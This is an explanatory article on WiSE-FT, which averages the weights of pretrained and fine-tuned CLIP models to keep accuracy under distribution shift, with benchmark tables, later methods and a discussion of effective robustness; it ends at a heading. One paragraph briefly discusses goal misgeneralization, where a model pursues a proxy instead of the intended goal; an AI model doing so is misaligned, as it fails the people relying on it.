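# Interpolating Between the Weights of Pretrained and Fine-Tuned Models for Robustness

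## What is interpolation between a pretrained and a fine-tuned model?

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Weight interpolation takes two versions of one network, from before and after a round of further training, and averages them weight by weight. The result is a complete network of the same size. The aim is to keep what the further training gained without losing what the earlier version could already do.

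Most large models are trained in two stages. Pretraining takes a long time and uses broad data that isn't chosen for any single task. Fine-tuning then continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller dataset for one task. The examples in this dataset define the reference distribution, the kind of data the fine-tuned model should handle well. In use, a model also receives data that differ from those examples. A classifier fine-tuned on photographs may receive a drawing, or a photograph taken from an odd angle. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift, and they call the differing data a shifted distribution.

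The best-known version of the method is WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning), which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They mainly studied CLIP, an image model, fine-tuned on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs labeled with 1,000 classes. CLIP is a useful example because it can sort ImageNet photographs into these classes even before fine-tuning.

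### How CLIP classifies without training on the task

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how OpenAI trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are trained together. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers, and both embeddings have the same length so that an image can be compared with a text. Each training batch contains 32,768 image-text pairs, so there are about a billion ways to match an image with a text, of which only 32,768 are real. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how nearly two embeddings point in the same direction) of the real pairs and lowers it for the false ones.

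This procedure does not use ImageNet's classes. To build an ImageNet classifier, one writes a caption for each of the 1,000 classes, such as "A photo of a lemon.", and passes the captions through the text encoder. The image encoder then embeds a new photograph, and the classifier predicts the class whose caption embedding is closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model performs the task without training on the task's data. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs.

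The wording of the captions affects accuracy. For example, ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points by putting each class name into the phrase "A photo of a ...", and by a further 3.5 points by averaging the embeddings of 80 different phrasings for each class.

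For interpolation, the useful fact is that these caption embeddings can serve as the last layer of an ordinary classifier. Write g(x) for the embedding of image x, a column of d numbers, and let k be the number of classes. Set the k caption embeddings side by side as the columns of a matrix W, with d rows and k columns. The product

g(x)ᵀW

is then a list of k numbers, one similarity for each class. An ordinary image classifier computes its raw class scores, or logits, in exactly this form; the only difference is that its W comes from labelled examples, while CLIP's comes from sentences. (CLIP also scales the similarities by a constant, which leaves their order unchanged.) Once W exists, the text encoder has no further part in classification. What remains is an image encoder and a matrix, with definite values for every weight.

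An ordinary pretrained network often has no output layer for the new classes, so whoever fine-tunes it must add one, usually with random weights. Until it is fine-tuned, the resulting classifier is no better than guessing, so averaging its weights with the fine-tuned ones is not useful. Wortsman and colleagues therefore restrict their method to pretrained models that can already do the task zero-shot. They stretched this restriction once, for a model pretrained on labelled photographs without captions, by matching its old classes to ImageNet's by hand to build a zero-shot classifier.

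### Five departures from ImageNet

To measure what happens away from the reference distribution, one needs test images that show ImageNet's classes but differ from its photographs in some other respect. Work on interpolation usually reports the average over five such sets, the "five ImageNet shifts":

- ImageNet-V2: 10,000 new photographs, which Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could.
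- ImageNet-R: 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, from Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.
- ImageNet Sketch: sketch-like images that match the ImageNet validation set in classes and size, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*.
- ObjectNet: objects that workers photographed in their own homes against random backgrounds, at random rotations and from random viewpoints, from Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, in *ObjectNet*; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet's.
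- ImageNet-A: 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 classes, which Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept because ResNet-50 classifiers got them wrong.

The five test sets differ in kind. ImageNet-V2 was meant to have no distribution shift, yet the classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested lost 11 to 14 points on it. ImageNet-R consists of material that ImageNet excluded by asking its annotators for photographs only. An average over the five can therefore hide accuracy rising on some sets and falling on others.

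### What fine-tuning gains and what it loses

Radford and colleagues noticed this problem in their first experiments with CLIP. They kept the image encoder fixed and trained a new final layer on ImageNet's training photographs. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, which they compare to about three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on seven shifted test sets (the five above and two made from video) fell slightly.

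Fine-tuning end to end, which changes the encoder as well as the final layer, is more common than fine-tuning only the final layer and reduces robustness more. The table gives the accuracies that Wortsman and colleagues measured for a large CLIP model before and after end-to-end fine-tuning.

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned end to end (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 86.2 | +9.6 |
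| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5 | 76.8 | +6.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 79.8 | −9.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 60.9 | 57.9 | −3.0 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 63.3 | −5.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 65.4 | −12.3 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 73.4 | 68.6 | −4.8 |

Accuracy also rises on ImageNet-V2, a near-copy of ImageNet. It falls on the other four shifts, and the drop on ImageNet-A is larger than the gain on ImageNet. When the same researchers changed only the final layer, mean accuracy over the five shifts fell by just 0.8 points, so most of the losses in the table come with the changes to the encoder.

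More training may make a model worse at recognising a lemon because the model learns to rely on cues that happen to work in the training photographs. For example, Wang and colleagues note that people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so the background predicts the label, but this fails for a photograph of a tortoise in the water. Fine-tuning on ImageNet can use any cue that lowers the error on ImageNet photographs, and its objective does not measure performance on drawings or unusual backgrounds. A zero-shot model has not been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so it has not learned cues specific to that dataset, although Radford and colleagues caution that it can still learn cues that its pretraining data share with the test data. They left open how much of the 9.2-point gain came from such cues. *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention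 in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026) starts partly from a related explanation, that full fine-tuning can distort the features a model learned in pretraining.

The loss of robustness is also hard to see from the reference data. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller CLIP model for ten passes over ImageNet at two learning rates, one ten times the other (the learning rate sets the size of each training step). The two runs differed by only 0.3 points in ImageNet accuracy but by as much as 8 points in accuracy under distribution shift, so someone who tunes such settings on ImageNet accuracy alone has almost no way to tell which ones preserve robustness.

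Recent papers still report this problem. For that smaller model, CLIP ViT-B/16, *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning raises ImageNet accuracy from 68.35% to 81.30% but lowers ImageNet-R accuracy from 77.60% to 65.60%. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) begins by describing the same problem and lists WiSE-FT among the first methods to address it.

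Goal misgeneralization is another reason to care about how a model behaves outside its fine-tuning data. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as a model keeping its abilities in new situations but pursuing something other than what its training intended. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) says it can arise when the training situations are too uniform, or when a proxy matches the intended goal during training but not afterwards. Pretraining covers a much wider range of situations than fine-tuning, so a model that stays closer to its pretrained behaviour may be less likely to adopt a proxy that fits only the fine-tuning data. This is a conjecture, and it assumes that the pretrained behaviour was desirable to begin with.

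### The two steps of WiSE-FT

Each version of CLIP in the table is strong where the other is weak, so it would be useful to combine their strengths in one model. Radford and colleagues tried something similar when they fitted final layers to a handful of labelled images. They added a penalty for moving away from the zero-shot classifier, but tuning often led to a penalty so heavy that the result was the zero-shot classifier again. WiSE-FT places no constraint on the training and combines the models afterwards.

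Interpolation starts with ordinary fine-tuning of the zero-shot model, whose weights θ0 include both the image encoder and the caption matrix W. Training on ImageNet's labelled photographs minimises the usual classification loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. In end-to-end fine-tuning, every weight can change, including the entries of W, which start as caption embeddings but are then treated like any other weights. This produces the fine-tuned model, with weights θ1.

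The remaining step is the average. Choose a mixing coefficient α between 0 and 1, and run the network with the weights

θ = (1 − α)θ0 + αθ1.

At α = 0 this is the zero-shot model, at α = 1 the fine-tuned one. The same formula can be written θ0 + α(θ1 − θ0), which is perhaps the easier way to picture it: start at the pretrained weights and go the fraction α of the way, in a straight line, towards the fine-tuned weights. In code the whole method takes a few lines:

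```
theta_0 = weights of the zero-shot model
theta_1 = fine_tune(theta_0, training_data)

for each name in theta_0:
    theta[name] = (1 - alpha) * theta_0[name] + alpha * theta_1[name]

load theta into the model
```

Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that a network had only three weights, with the values 0.80, −0.30 and 1.20 before fine-tuning and 1.00, 0.10 and 1.10 after it. With α = 0.5 each new weight lies halfway between its two old values:

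- 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.90
- 0.5 × (−0.30) + 0.5 × 0.10 = −0.10
- 0.5 × 1.20 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.15

With α = 0.25, the same three weights would be 0.85, −0.20 and 1.175, closer to the pretrained values. A real network has many millions of weights, and the calculation is the same for each. Every weight in one model must have a counterpart in the other, which is the case as long as fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture.

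Interpolation requires keeping a copy of the pretrained weights, but it doesn't lengthen fine-tuning, and the result is a single network that runs as fast as either original model. Trying another value of α requires only averaging the weights again and testing the result, with no new training. Wortsman and colleagues suggest α = 0.5 for users who know nothing specific about the data their model will encounter.

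An interpolated network may not work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights, and averaging two models' weights need not produce a compromise between their behaviors. If two networks are trained separately from random starting weights, averaging their weights generally produces a network that classifies no better than chance. A pretrained model and its fine-tuned version are an exception. In the experiments on CLIP, accuracy stayed high all along the line between them, and the halfway model was more accurate on average across the five shifts than either endpoint.

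## How much accuracy does interpolation gain under distribution shift?

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-L/14@336 end to end, which lowered its accuracy under distribution shift by almost five points. The fine-tuned model scores 86.2% on ImageNet and averages 68.6% on the five ImageNet shifts. Averaging its weights equally with the zero-shot weights (α = 0.5) raises these scores to 86.8% and 76.9%. The 8.3-point gain under shift removes about a quarter of the fine-tuned model's errors there.

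The halfway model beats both the zero-shot and fine-tuned models on each of the five test sets, but by very different margins. On ImageNet-A, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 12 points, while the halfway model scores about 2 points above the zero-shot model. On ImageNet-R, it scores only 0.4 points above the zero-shot model, so nearly all of its gain over the fine-tuned model is accuracy that fine-tuning had lost.

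The smaller CLIP ViT-B/16 behaves similarly. The table gives both models' accuracy (%) on ImageNet and under distribution shift as α goes from 0 to 1.

| α | ViT-L/14@336, ImageNet | ViT-L/14@336, five shifts | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, five shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 76.6 | 73.3 | 68.3 | 58.1 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 75.5 | 72.9 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 76.4 | 62.5 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 77.3 | 78.9 | 63.3 |
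| 0.4 | 86.2 | 77.3 | 80.5 | 63.5 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| 0.6 | 87.1 | 76.0 | 82.4 | 61.9 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 74.9 | 82.6 | 60.6 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 | 82.5 | 58.9 |
| 0.9 | 86.7 | 71.2 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 81.3 | 53.8 |

Accuracy in all four columns rises and then falls as α increases. For the large model, every α in the table from 0.4 to 0.8 matches or beats the fine-tuned model on ImageNet and the zero-shot model under shift. The same holds for the smaller model from 0.5 to 0.8. Even at α = 0.9, close to the fine-tuned weights, the large model gains 2.6 points under shift and 0.5 on ImageNet over the fine-tuned model.

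Interpolation also changes which kind of fine-tuning is more accurate under distribution shift. Without it, training only the final layer reaches 72.6%, compared with 68.6% for end-to-end training. At α = 0.5, end-to-end training leads by 76.9% to 75.9%, and it is also 3.1 points more accurate on ImageNet.

With some other pretrained models, interpolating halfway (α = 0.5) lowers ImageNet accuracy. ALIGN, an image-text model similar to CLIP but pretrained on different data, gained 3.4 points under shift and lost 1.9 on ImageNet. The model pretrained on labelled photographs, for which Wortsman and colleagues had matched the classes by hand, gained 2.3 points under shift and lost 2.5 on ImageNet. At α = 0.8, both models came within 0.2 points of their fine-tuned ImageNet accuracy and still gained just over 2 points under shift. BASIC-L, a third image-text model, gained 7.1 points under shift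 and 0.4 on ImageNet at α = 0.5, but its 83.4% accuracy under shift was still slightly below the 84.1% it had before fine-tuning.

### Satellites, wildlife, video and ordinary test sets

The five ImageNet shifts share one reference dataset, and zero-shot CLIP is good at all of them. Wortsman and colleagues therefore tried six more shifts, on some of which the zero-shot model is very poor:

- FMoW contains satellite images, and its test images differ from the training images in place and time. The score is accuracy in the worst region.
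- iWildCam contains photographs of wild animals, tested at locations that do not appear in the training data. The score is macro F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms for each species and then averages over species, so that a rare species counts as much as a common one.
- CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are reproductions of CIFAR-10, a standard set of very small images in ten classes.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust consist of video frames.

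| Shifted test set | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | α = 0.5 (%) | Gain over fine-tuned (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | +3.5 |
| iWildCam | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | +6.2 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 92.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | +1.7 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 93.4 | +2.1 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | 95.9 | 86.5 | 95.5 | +9.0 |
| YTBB-Robust | 95.8 | 66.5 | 89.7 | +23.2 |

Accuracy on the matching reference data fell by at most 0.3 points, and on iWildCam the reference score rose by 3.7.

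The largest gain in the table, 23 points on YTBB-Robust at α = 0.5, is the least impressive because it recovers only part of the 29 points lost in fine-tuning (here of the final layer only, as on the other video set). The zero-shot model is still more accurate on those videos. The gain on iWildCam is more surprising. The zero-shot model scores only 15.5% there and seems to have little to contribute, yet averaging its weights with those of the fine-tuned model improves on the fine-tuned model's accuracy by 6 points.

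Interpolation also helps where there is no shift at all. On seven ordinary datasets, with training and test images from the same source, the halfway model beat the fine-tuned model every time:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned (%) | α = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.6 | 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 92.2 | 93.3 |
| Stanford Cars | 91.6 | 93.3 |
| Describable Textures | 81.9 | 84.6 |
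| SUN397 (scenes) | 80.7 | 83.2 |
| Food-101 | 94.4 | 96.1 |

The gains look small because accuracy was already high, but the number of errors falls by between 4% (on ImageNet) and 49% (on CIFAR-10). Accuracy improves even though fine-tuning optimises for exactly this kind of data, so one would expect any move away from its solution to reduce accuracy.

The benefit persists when labelled images are scarce. Wortsman and colleagues trained final layers on between 1 and 50 images per class from the same seven datasets. With one image per class, the fine-tuned classifier was worse than the zero-shot one, and mixtures close to the zero-shot weights did well. As the number of images increased, the better mixtures were closer to the fine-tuned weights. They also compared interpolation with CoOp, which leaves CLIP's weights fixed and learns the wording of the captions as a list of numbers. With 16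 ImageNet images per class, end-to-end fine-tuning followed by interpolation at α = 0.5 beat CoOp by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 3.2 on ImageNet-R.

### Could gentler fine-tuning do the same?

Simpler ways to keep a model close to its pretrained weights include lowering the learning rate, making fewer passes over the data, stopping early, and penalising the distance from θ0 during training. If any of these worked as well, interpolation would be little more than a convenience.

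The two learning rates compared earlier, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 3 × 10⁻⁶, gave almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but accuracy under distribution shift differed by up to 8 points. Over a wider range, raising the learning rate from 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ increased ImageNet accuracy by 5 points but reduced accuracy under shift by 8. Choosing the learning rate by ImageNet accuracy therefore tends to reduce robustness.

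Wortsman and colleagues plotted accuracy under distribution shift against ImageNet accuracy for ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned with smaller learning rates, shorter training or early stopping. Standard fine-tuning at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ had produced a model with low robustness. They interpolated between this model and the pretrained one, and drew the resulting curve on the same plot. The other models all lay below the curve, so at equal ImageNet accuracy the interpolated model was more accurate under shift.

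The distance penalty fared no better. It adds the term

λ‖θ − θ0‖²

to the training loss, where ‖θ − θ0‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all the weights and λ sets how heavily they count. A large λ holds the model near its starting point, so varying λ also traces a path between the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model. That path ran below the interpolation curve too. In these experiments only other ways of averaging weights, such as a moving average over the training run, reached the curve.

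Changing α also requires no new training, unlike changing λ or the learning rate, so one can fine-tune once with a fairly aggressive setting and decide afterwards how much of the change in the weights to keep.

The people who proposed the method made these comparisons using one CLIP model and one reference dataset, although they found a similar pattern with stronger data augmentation (random cropping, flipping and colour changes during training). *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* incidentally provides some outside support. It compares recent methods on ImageNet and four of the five shifts, leaving out ObjectNet, and takes its result for ordinary fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 from a 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the same network to the same ImageNet accuracy, 81.3%, but their model averages 54.9% on the four shifts,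 compared with 59.1% for the model from Kim and colleagues.

The interpolated ViT-B/16 averages 64.4% on those four sets. That is 9.5 points above the fine-tuned model it came from, but only 5.3 points above Kim and colleagues' better run. The headline gains therefore depend partly on how much the fine-tuning harmed the model, and they are smaller when the fine-tuning was careful.

### Newer methods on the same benchmarks

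Several methods since 2021 change the fine-tuning itself. FLYP ("fine-tune like you pretrain") keeps CLIP's original objective of matching images with texts and updates both encoders. CaRot builds on this and trains the model to match the predictions of a copy whose weights are a moving average of its own, so it already uses a form of weight averaging. StarFT, from Kim and colleagues, uses text written by a language model to discourage the fine-tuned model from relying on misleading cues.

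*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) introduced SAE-FT, which works only on the image encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary, here 16 out of 2,048 for ViT-B/16. SAE-FT trains one on the zero-shot model's embeddings and then freezes it. During fine-tuning, SAE-FT penalises changes in an image's embedding that the dictionary cannot express, as well as the use of features that were inactive for that image in the zero-shot model. The encoder can still strengthen or weaken features that were already active.

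| Method | ViT-B/16, ImageNet (%) | ViT-B/16, four shifts (%) | ViT-L/14, ImageNet (%) | ViT-L/14, four shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.3 | 59.5 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 84.7 | 65.2 |
| FLYP | 82.6 | 60.6 | 86.2 | 72.8 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 63.7 | 87.0 | 75.6 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 86.4 | 76.2 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 86.5 | 76.0 |
| Interpolation (WiSE-FT) | 81.7 | 64.4 | 86.1 | 75.8 |

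After five years of work, newer methods beat interpolation by less than half a point under shift. They do better on ImageNet itself, where SAE-FT leads by 1.2 points with ViT-B/16. But the table shows only one point on interpolation's curve, and interpolation compares less well at matched ImageNet accuracy. With ViT-B/16, its ImageNet accuracy peaks at 82.6%, first reached at α = 0.65, where its average over the same four shifts is 62.8%, almost 2 points below SAE-FT. Some of this gap may come from the fine-tuned model that Wortsman and colleagues started from, since the interpolation figures for ViT-B/16 are theirs and the other rows come from different training runs.

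The SAE-FT experiments provide a cleaner test, with a new run of interpolation on SigLIP2, an image-text model from 2025. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 82.8% on ImageNet and 60.5% on the four shifts. Interpolation at α = 0.5 raised these to 84.8% and 72.8%, and SAE-FT reached 85.3% and 73.0%. Averaging two sets of weights therefore gave most of SAE-FT's improvement over ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet and nearly all of it on the shifts.

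In the same experiments, a plain penalty on the squared change in each image's embedding, with no autoencoder, scored 82.8% on ImageNet and 64.5% under shift with ViT-B/16, practically the same as SAE-FT. The earlier result that penalties do worse than interpolation therefore seems to apply to penalties on how far the weights move, since penalising how far the embeddings move is at least as good as interpolating. The embedding penalty made training steps only about 2% longer and needed about 590 MB of extra memory for the frozen copy of the encoder. Someone who can still choose how to fine-tune may prefer it, but interpolation has the advantage when the fine-tuned model already exists.

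On iWildCam and FMoW, interpolation does much worse in these experiments than in the original ones. With ViT-B/16 and α = 0.5, it scored 30.8% on the shifted iWildCam data, below the 35.6% listed for ordinary fine-tuning, and it trailed fine-tuning by 8.6 points on the reference data. Choosing the best α (0.8) raised the shifted score to 33.1%, which is still below fine-tuning. This comparison is suspect because α = 1 returns the fine-tuned model, so the best α should do at least as well as fine-tuning. The fine-tuning scores come from Kim and colleagues, whose run was probably stronger than the one that supplied the weights for interpolation. Still, α = 0.5 is a poor default here, scoring 6.2 points below α = 0.8 on the reference data. The smaller CLIP model scores only 8.7% zero-shot on those images, so giving its weights half the mix may be too much. On FMoW, the best α was 0.9, which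 scored 42.1% in the worst region, compared with 42.8% for SAE-FT.

### Infrared cameras and camera traps

*WiSE-OD* (Medeiros, Belal and colleagues, 2025) extends the method from image classification to object detection, where a network must locate objects as well as name them. Large infrared datasets are rare, so people usually take a detector pretrained on colour photographs and fine-tune it on infrared images. Medeiros and colleagues did this with LLVIP, a set of surveillance images with labelled pedestrians, and kept the original output layers so that the pretrained and fine-tuned weights still matched. To create a shift, they applied 14 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and low contrast, to the test images at the highest severity. They report AP50, the average precision when a predicted box must overlap the true box by at least half to count as correct.

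Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 93.7 on clean infrared images after fine-tuning but only 56.4 on average over the corruptions. Interpolation at a fixed α of 0.5 raised these scores to 96.1 and 75.1. It also beat two common ways of protecting a pretrained network: training only the output layers (91.8 and 71.0), and training the output layers first, then the whole network (92.2 and 70.0).

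The results varied widely between image corruptions. With artificial snow, the zero-shot detector scored 33.7 and the fine-tuned one 13.5, but the network with weights halfway between theirs scored 66.0. With low contrast, fine-tuning reduced the score from 47.5 to zero, and interpolation raised it only to 10.6. A good average can hide a condition under which the detector barely works, and low contrast is not unusual for a night-time surveillance camera. The corruptions are also software effects applied to existing images, so the average gain of 18.7 points may not carry over to real fog or a failing sensor.

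Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, used interpolation as a last step after other remedies, whereas it was the whole method in the infrared study. They collected images from 546 fixed wildlife cameras and divided each camera's record into periods of about a month. At each step, a model may train on everything up to that point and is tested on the next period. The shift comes from changes in the season, the weather and the animals passing by.

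Jeon and colleagues started with BioCLIP 2, a CLIP-like model pretrained on biological images. Its zero-shot accuracy on 20 representative cameras, averaged over species, was 75.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the past data reduced this to 53.2%, partly because the two most common species at a camera make up about 71% of its images. The researchers then used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to them, and a loss that corrects for how often each species appears. Together these raised accuracy to 82.2%.

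Jeon and colleagues tested interpolation on top of this recipe with 50 more cameras, where it raised accuracy from 79.8% to 83.2%. Adding a constant to the scores of rare or absent species did about as well, at 83.7%, and a model trained on all periods at once, including future ones, reached 87.0%. The 3.4-point gain from interpolation is an upper limit because they chose the mixing weight α with knowledge of the test results, and so could keep the fine-tuned model wherever mixing did not help. The 50 cameras were also ones where training on the full record was known to beat the zero-shot model. It is still unknown how much of the gain would remain if α had to be fixed before the next month's pictures arrived, as it would at a working camera.

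## Is effective robustness a sound measure of these gains?

A model that improves on ImageNet usually improves on ObjectNet and ImageNet-V2 too, whatever caused the improvement. Interpolation raised fine-tuned CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet as well as under distribution shift, so part of the gain under shift could just reflect the gain on ImageNet. Effective robustness is meant to exclude that part by counting only the accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy predicts. It works well for comparing models trained on the same dataset but is harder to interpret for CLIP, though the main case for interpolation doesn't depend on it.

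In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure with an example. One model scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while the first model's drops only 5. Ranking the models by shifted accuracy alone would not show this difference.

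### The baseline

To compute effective robustness, one collects models trained only on the reference data, without any special attention to robustness, and measures each model's accuracy on both test sets. A curve β fitted to these pairs predicts shifted accuracy from reference accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = Acc_shift(f) − β(Acc_ref(f)).

If β predicts 60% accuracy under shift for a model with 75% reference accuracy, and the model scores 68%, its effective robustness is 8 points. A model that falls on the curve has an effective robustness of zero.

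The curve is a straight line once both accuracies are on a logit scale, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). Least squares gives the slope s and the offset t in

logit(β(x)) = s · logit(x) + t.

Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line on ordinary axes can hold only over a limited range. The logit maps 50% to 0, 90% to 2.2 and 99% to 4.6, stretching both ends of the range without limit. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found empirically that the trends are much closer to straight lines on this scale, or on the similar probit scale, than on ordinary axes.

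The line can fit very closely. For the 78 standard ImageNet models that Taori and colleagues used, it accounts for nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-V2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet. Most models with deliberate robustness measures, such as special data augmentation, also lay close to the line. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and not reliably. One network trained on 11,000 classes had 2.1 points of effective robustness, while another trained on 300 million images had −0.2. Robustness to artificial corruptions was only weakly correlated (0.24) with robustness on ImageNet-V2. This is a reason for caution about the infrared detectors, whose shifts were all artificial.

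Miller and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 3,000 models and to other kinds of data, including satellite images. Nearest-neighbour classifiers fell on the same lines as modern networks. Longer training, different settings or more data of the same kind moved a model along its line but not above it.

They also give a simple model of why a line appears. Suppose the data have two classes, centred at μ and −μ, with the same spread σ in every direction. A linear classifier that decides by the sign of vᵀx is correct with probability Φ(m), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and m = vᵀμ/(σ‖v‖). Now let the shift replace μ with aμ + bu, where u is a random direction of length 1, and multiply the spread by c. The accuracy becomes Φ(m′), with

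m′ = (a/c) · m + (b/(cσ)) · vᵀu/‖v‖.

The first term is a straight line on the probit scale, with the same slope for every classifier. The second term depends on how closely v aligns with u. In high dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this term is nearly zero and all the classifiers lie close to one line.

The term can be nonzero for a pretrained model, because its pretraining data may contain information about u. A model that has seen many captioned drawings has learned something about how drawings differ from photographs. Real networks and images are far more complicated, but the calculation shows how pretraining could raise a model above a line that holds under other changes in training. According to Wortsman and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP was the first method with substantial effective robustness across all five ImageNet shifts.

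### The coin-flip test

Effective robustness can also arise trivially, by choosing at random between two models that have none. Suppose the baseline is logit(shift) = logit(ref) − 1. A model with 30% reference accuracy lies on this made-up baseline if it scores 13.6% under shift, and a model with 90% lies on it at 76.8%. If a fair coin decides which model classifies each image, the expected scores are the averages, 60% and 45.2%. The baseline predicts only 35.6% under shift for a reference accuracy of 60%, so the pair has almost 10 points of effective robustness.

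Choosing between the two models' predictions by coin flip can raise effective robustness because the baseline is a straight line only on logit-scaled axes. On ordinary axes, the coin flips give accuracies on a straight line between the two models, while the baseline is curved and here runs below that line. Miller and colleagues note that mixing a model's predictions with random guesses also raises effective robustness, even though it makes the model worse on both test sets.

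This could matter for interpolation, since the pretrained and fine-tuned models also differ in reference accuracy. If the averaged network behaved like a random mixture of the two models, it might look robust on a logit plot without being useful. The table compares the averaged network with such a mixture for CLIP ViT-B/16, using the accuracies Wortsman and colleagues report for each test set.

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Fair coin (%) | α = 0.5 (%) | α = 0.5 minus coin (points) |
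|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 | 74.8 | 81.7 | +6.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 70.9 | 66.4 | 72.8 | +6.4 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.6 | 65.6 | 71.6 | 78.7 | +7.1 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.2 | 46.3 | 47.3 | 53.9 | +6.6 |
| ObjectNet | 53.0 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 57.3 | +6.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 36.7 | 43.3 | 52.2 | +8.9 |
| Mean of the five shifts | 58.1 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 63.0 | +7.0 |

The interpolated model is at least 6 points more accurate on every test set than choosing between the two models with a fair coin. Biasing the coin would not close the gap, because choosing this way cannot be more accurate than always using the better model, and the interpolated model beats both in every row. Wortsman and colleagues made the same comparison at every α on ImageNet and each of the five shifts, and found that interpolation did at least as well as choosing the fine-tuned model with probability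 α. The artefact therefore does not explain the gain.

Effective robustness can also mislead because a change to a model can increase it while making the model less accurate. Taori and colleagues therefore paired it with relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy caused by an intervention. Adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to fool it, shows why both are needed. On the video frames of ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but among the ResNet-50 networks the training lowered shifted accuracy by an average of 8.5 points.

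Interpolation passes both tests. At α = 0.5, ViT-B/16 gains 9.2 points under shift over the fine-tuned model, while its ImageNet accuracy rises by only 0.4 points. Any reasonable baseline predicts nearly the same accuracy under shift for two models with such similar ImageNet accuracy, so most of the 9.2 points count as effective robustness.

### A baseline that depends on the training data

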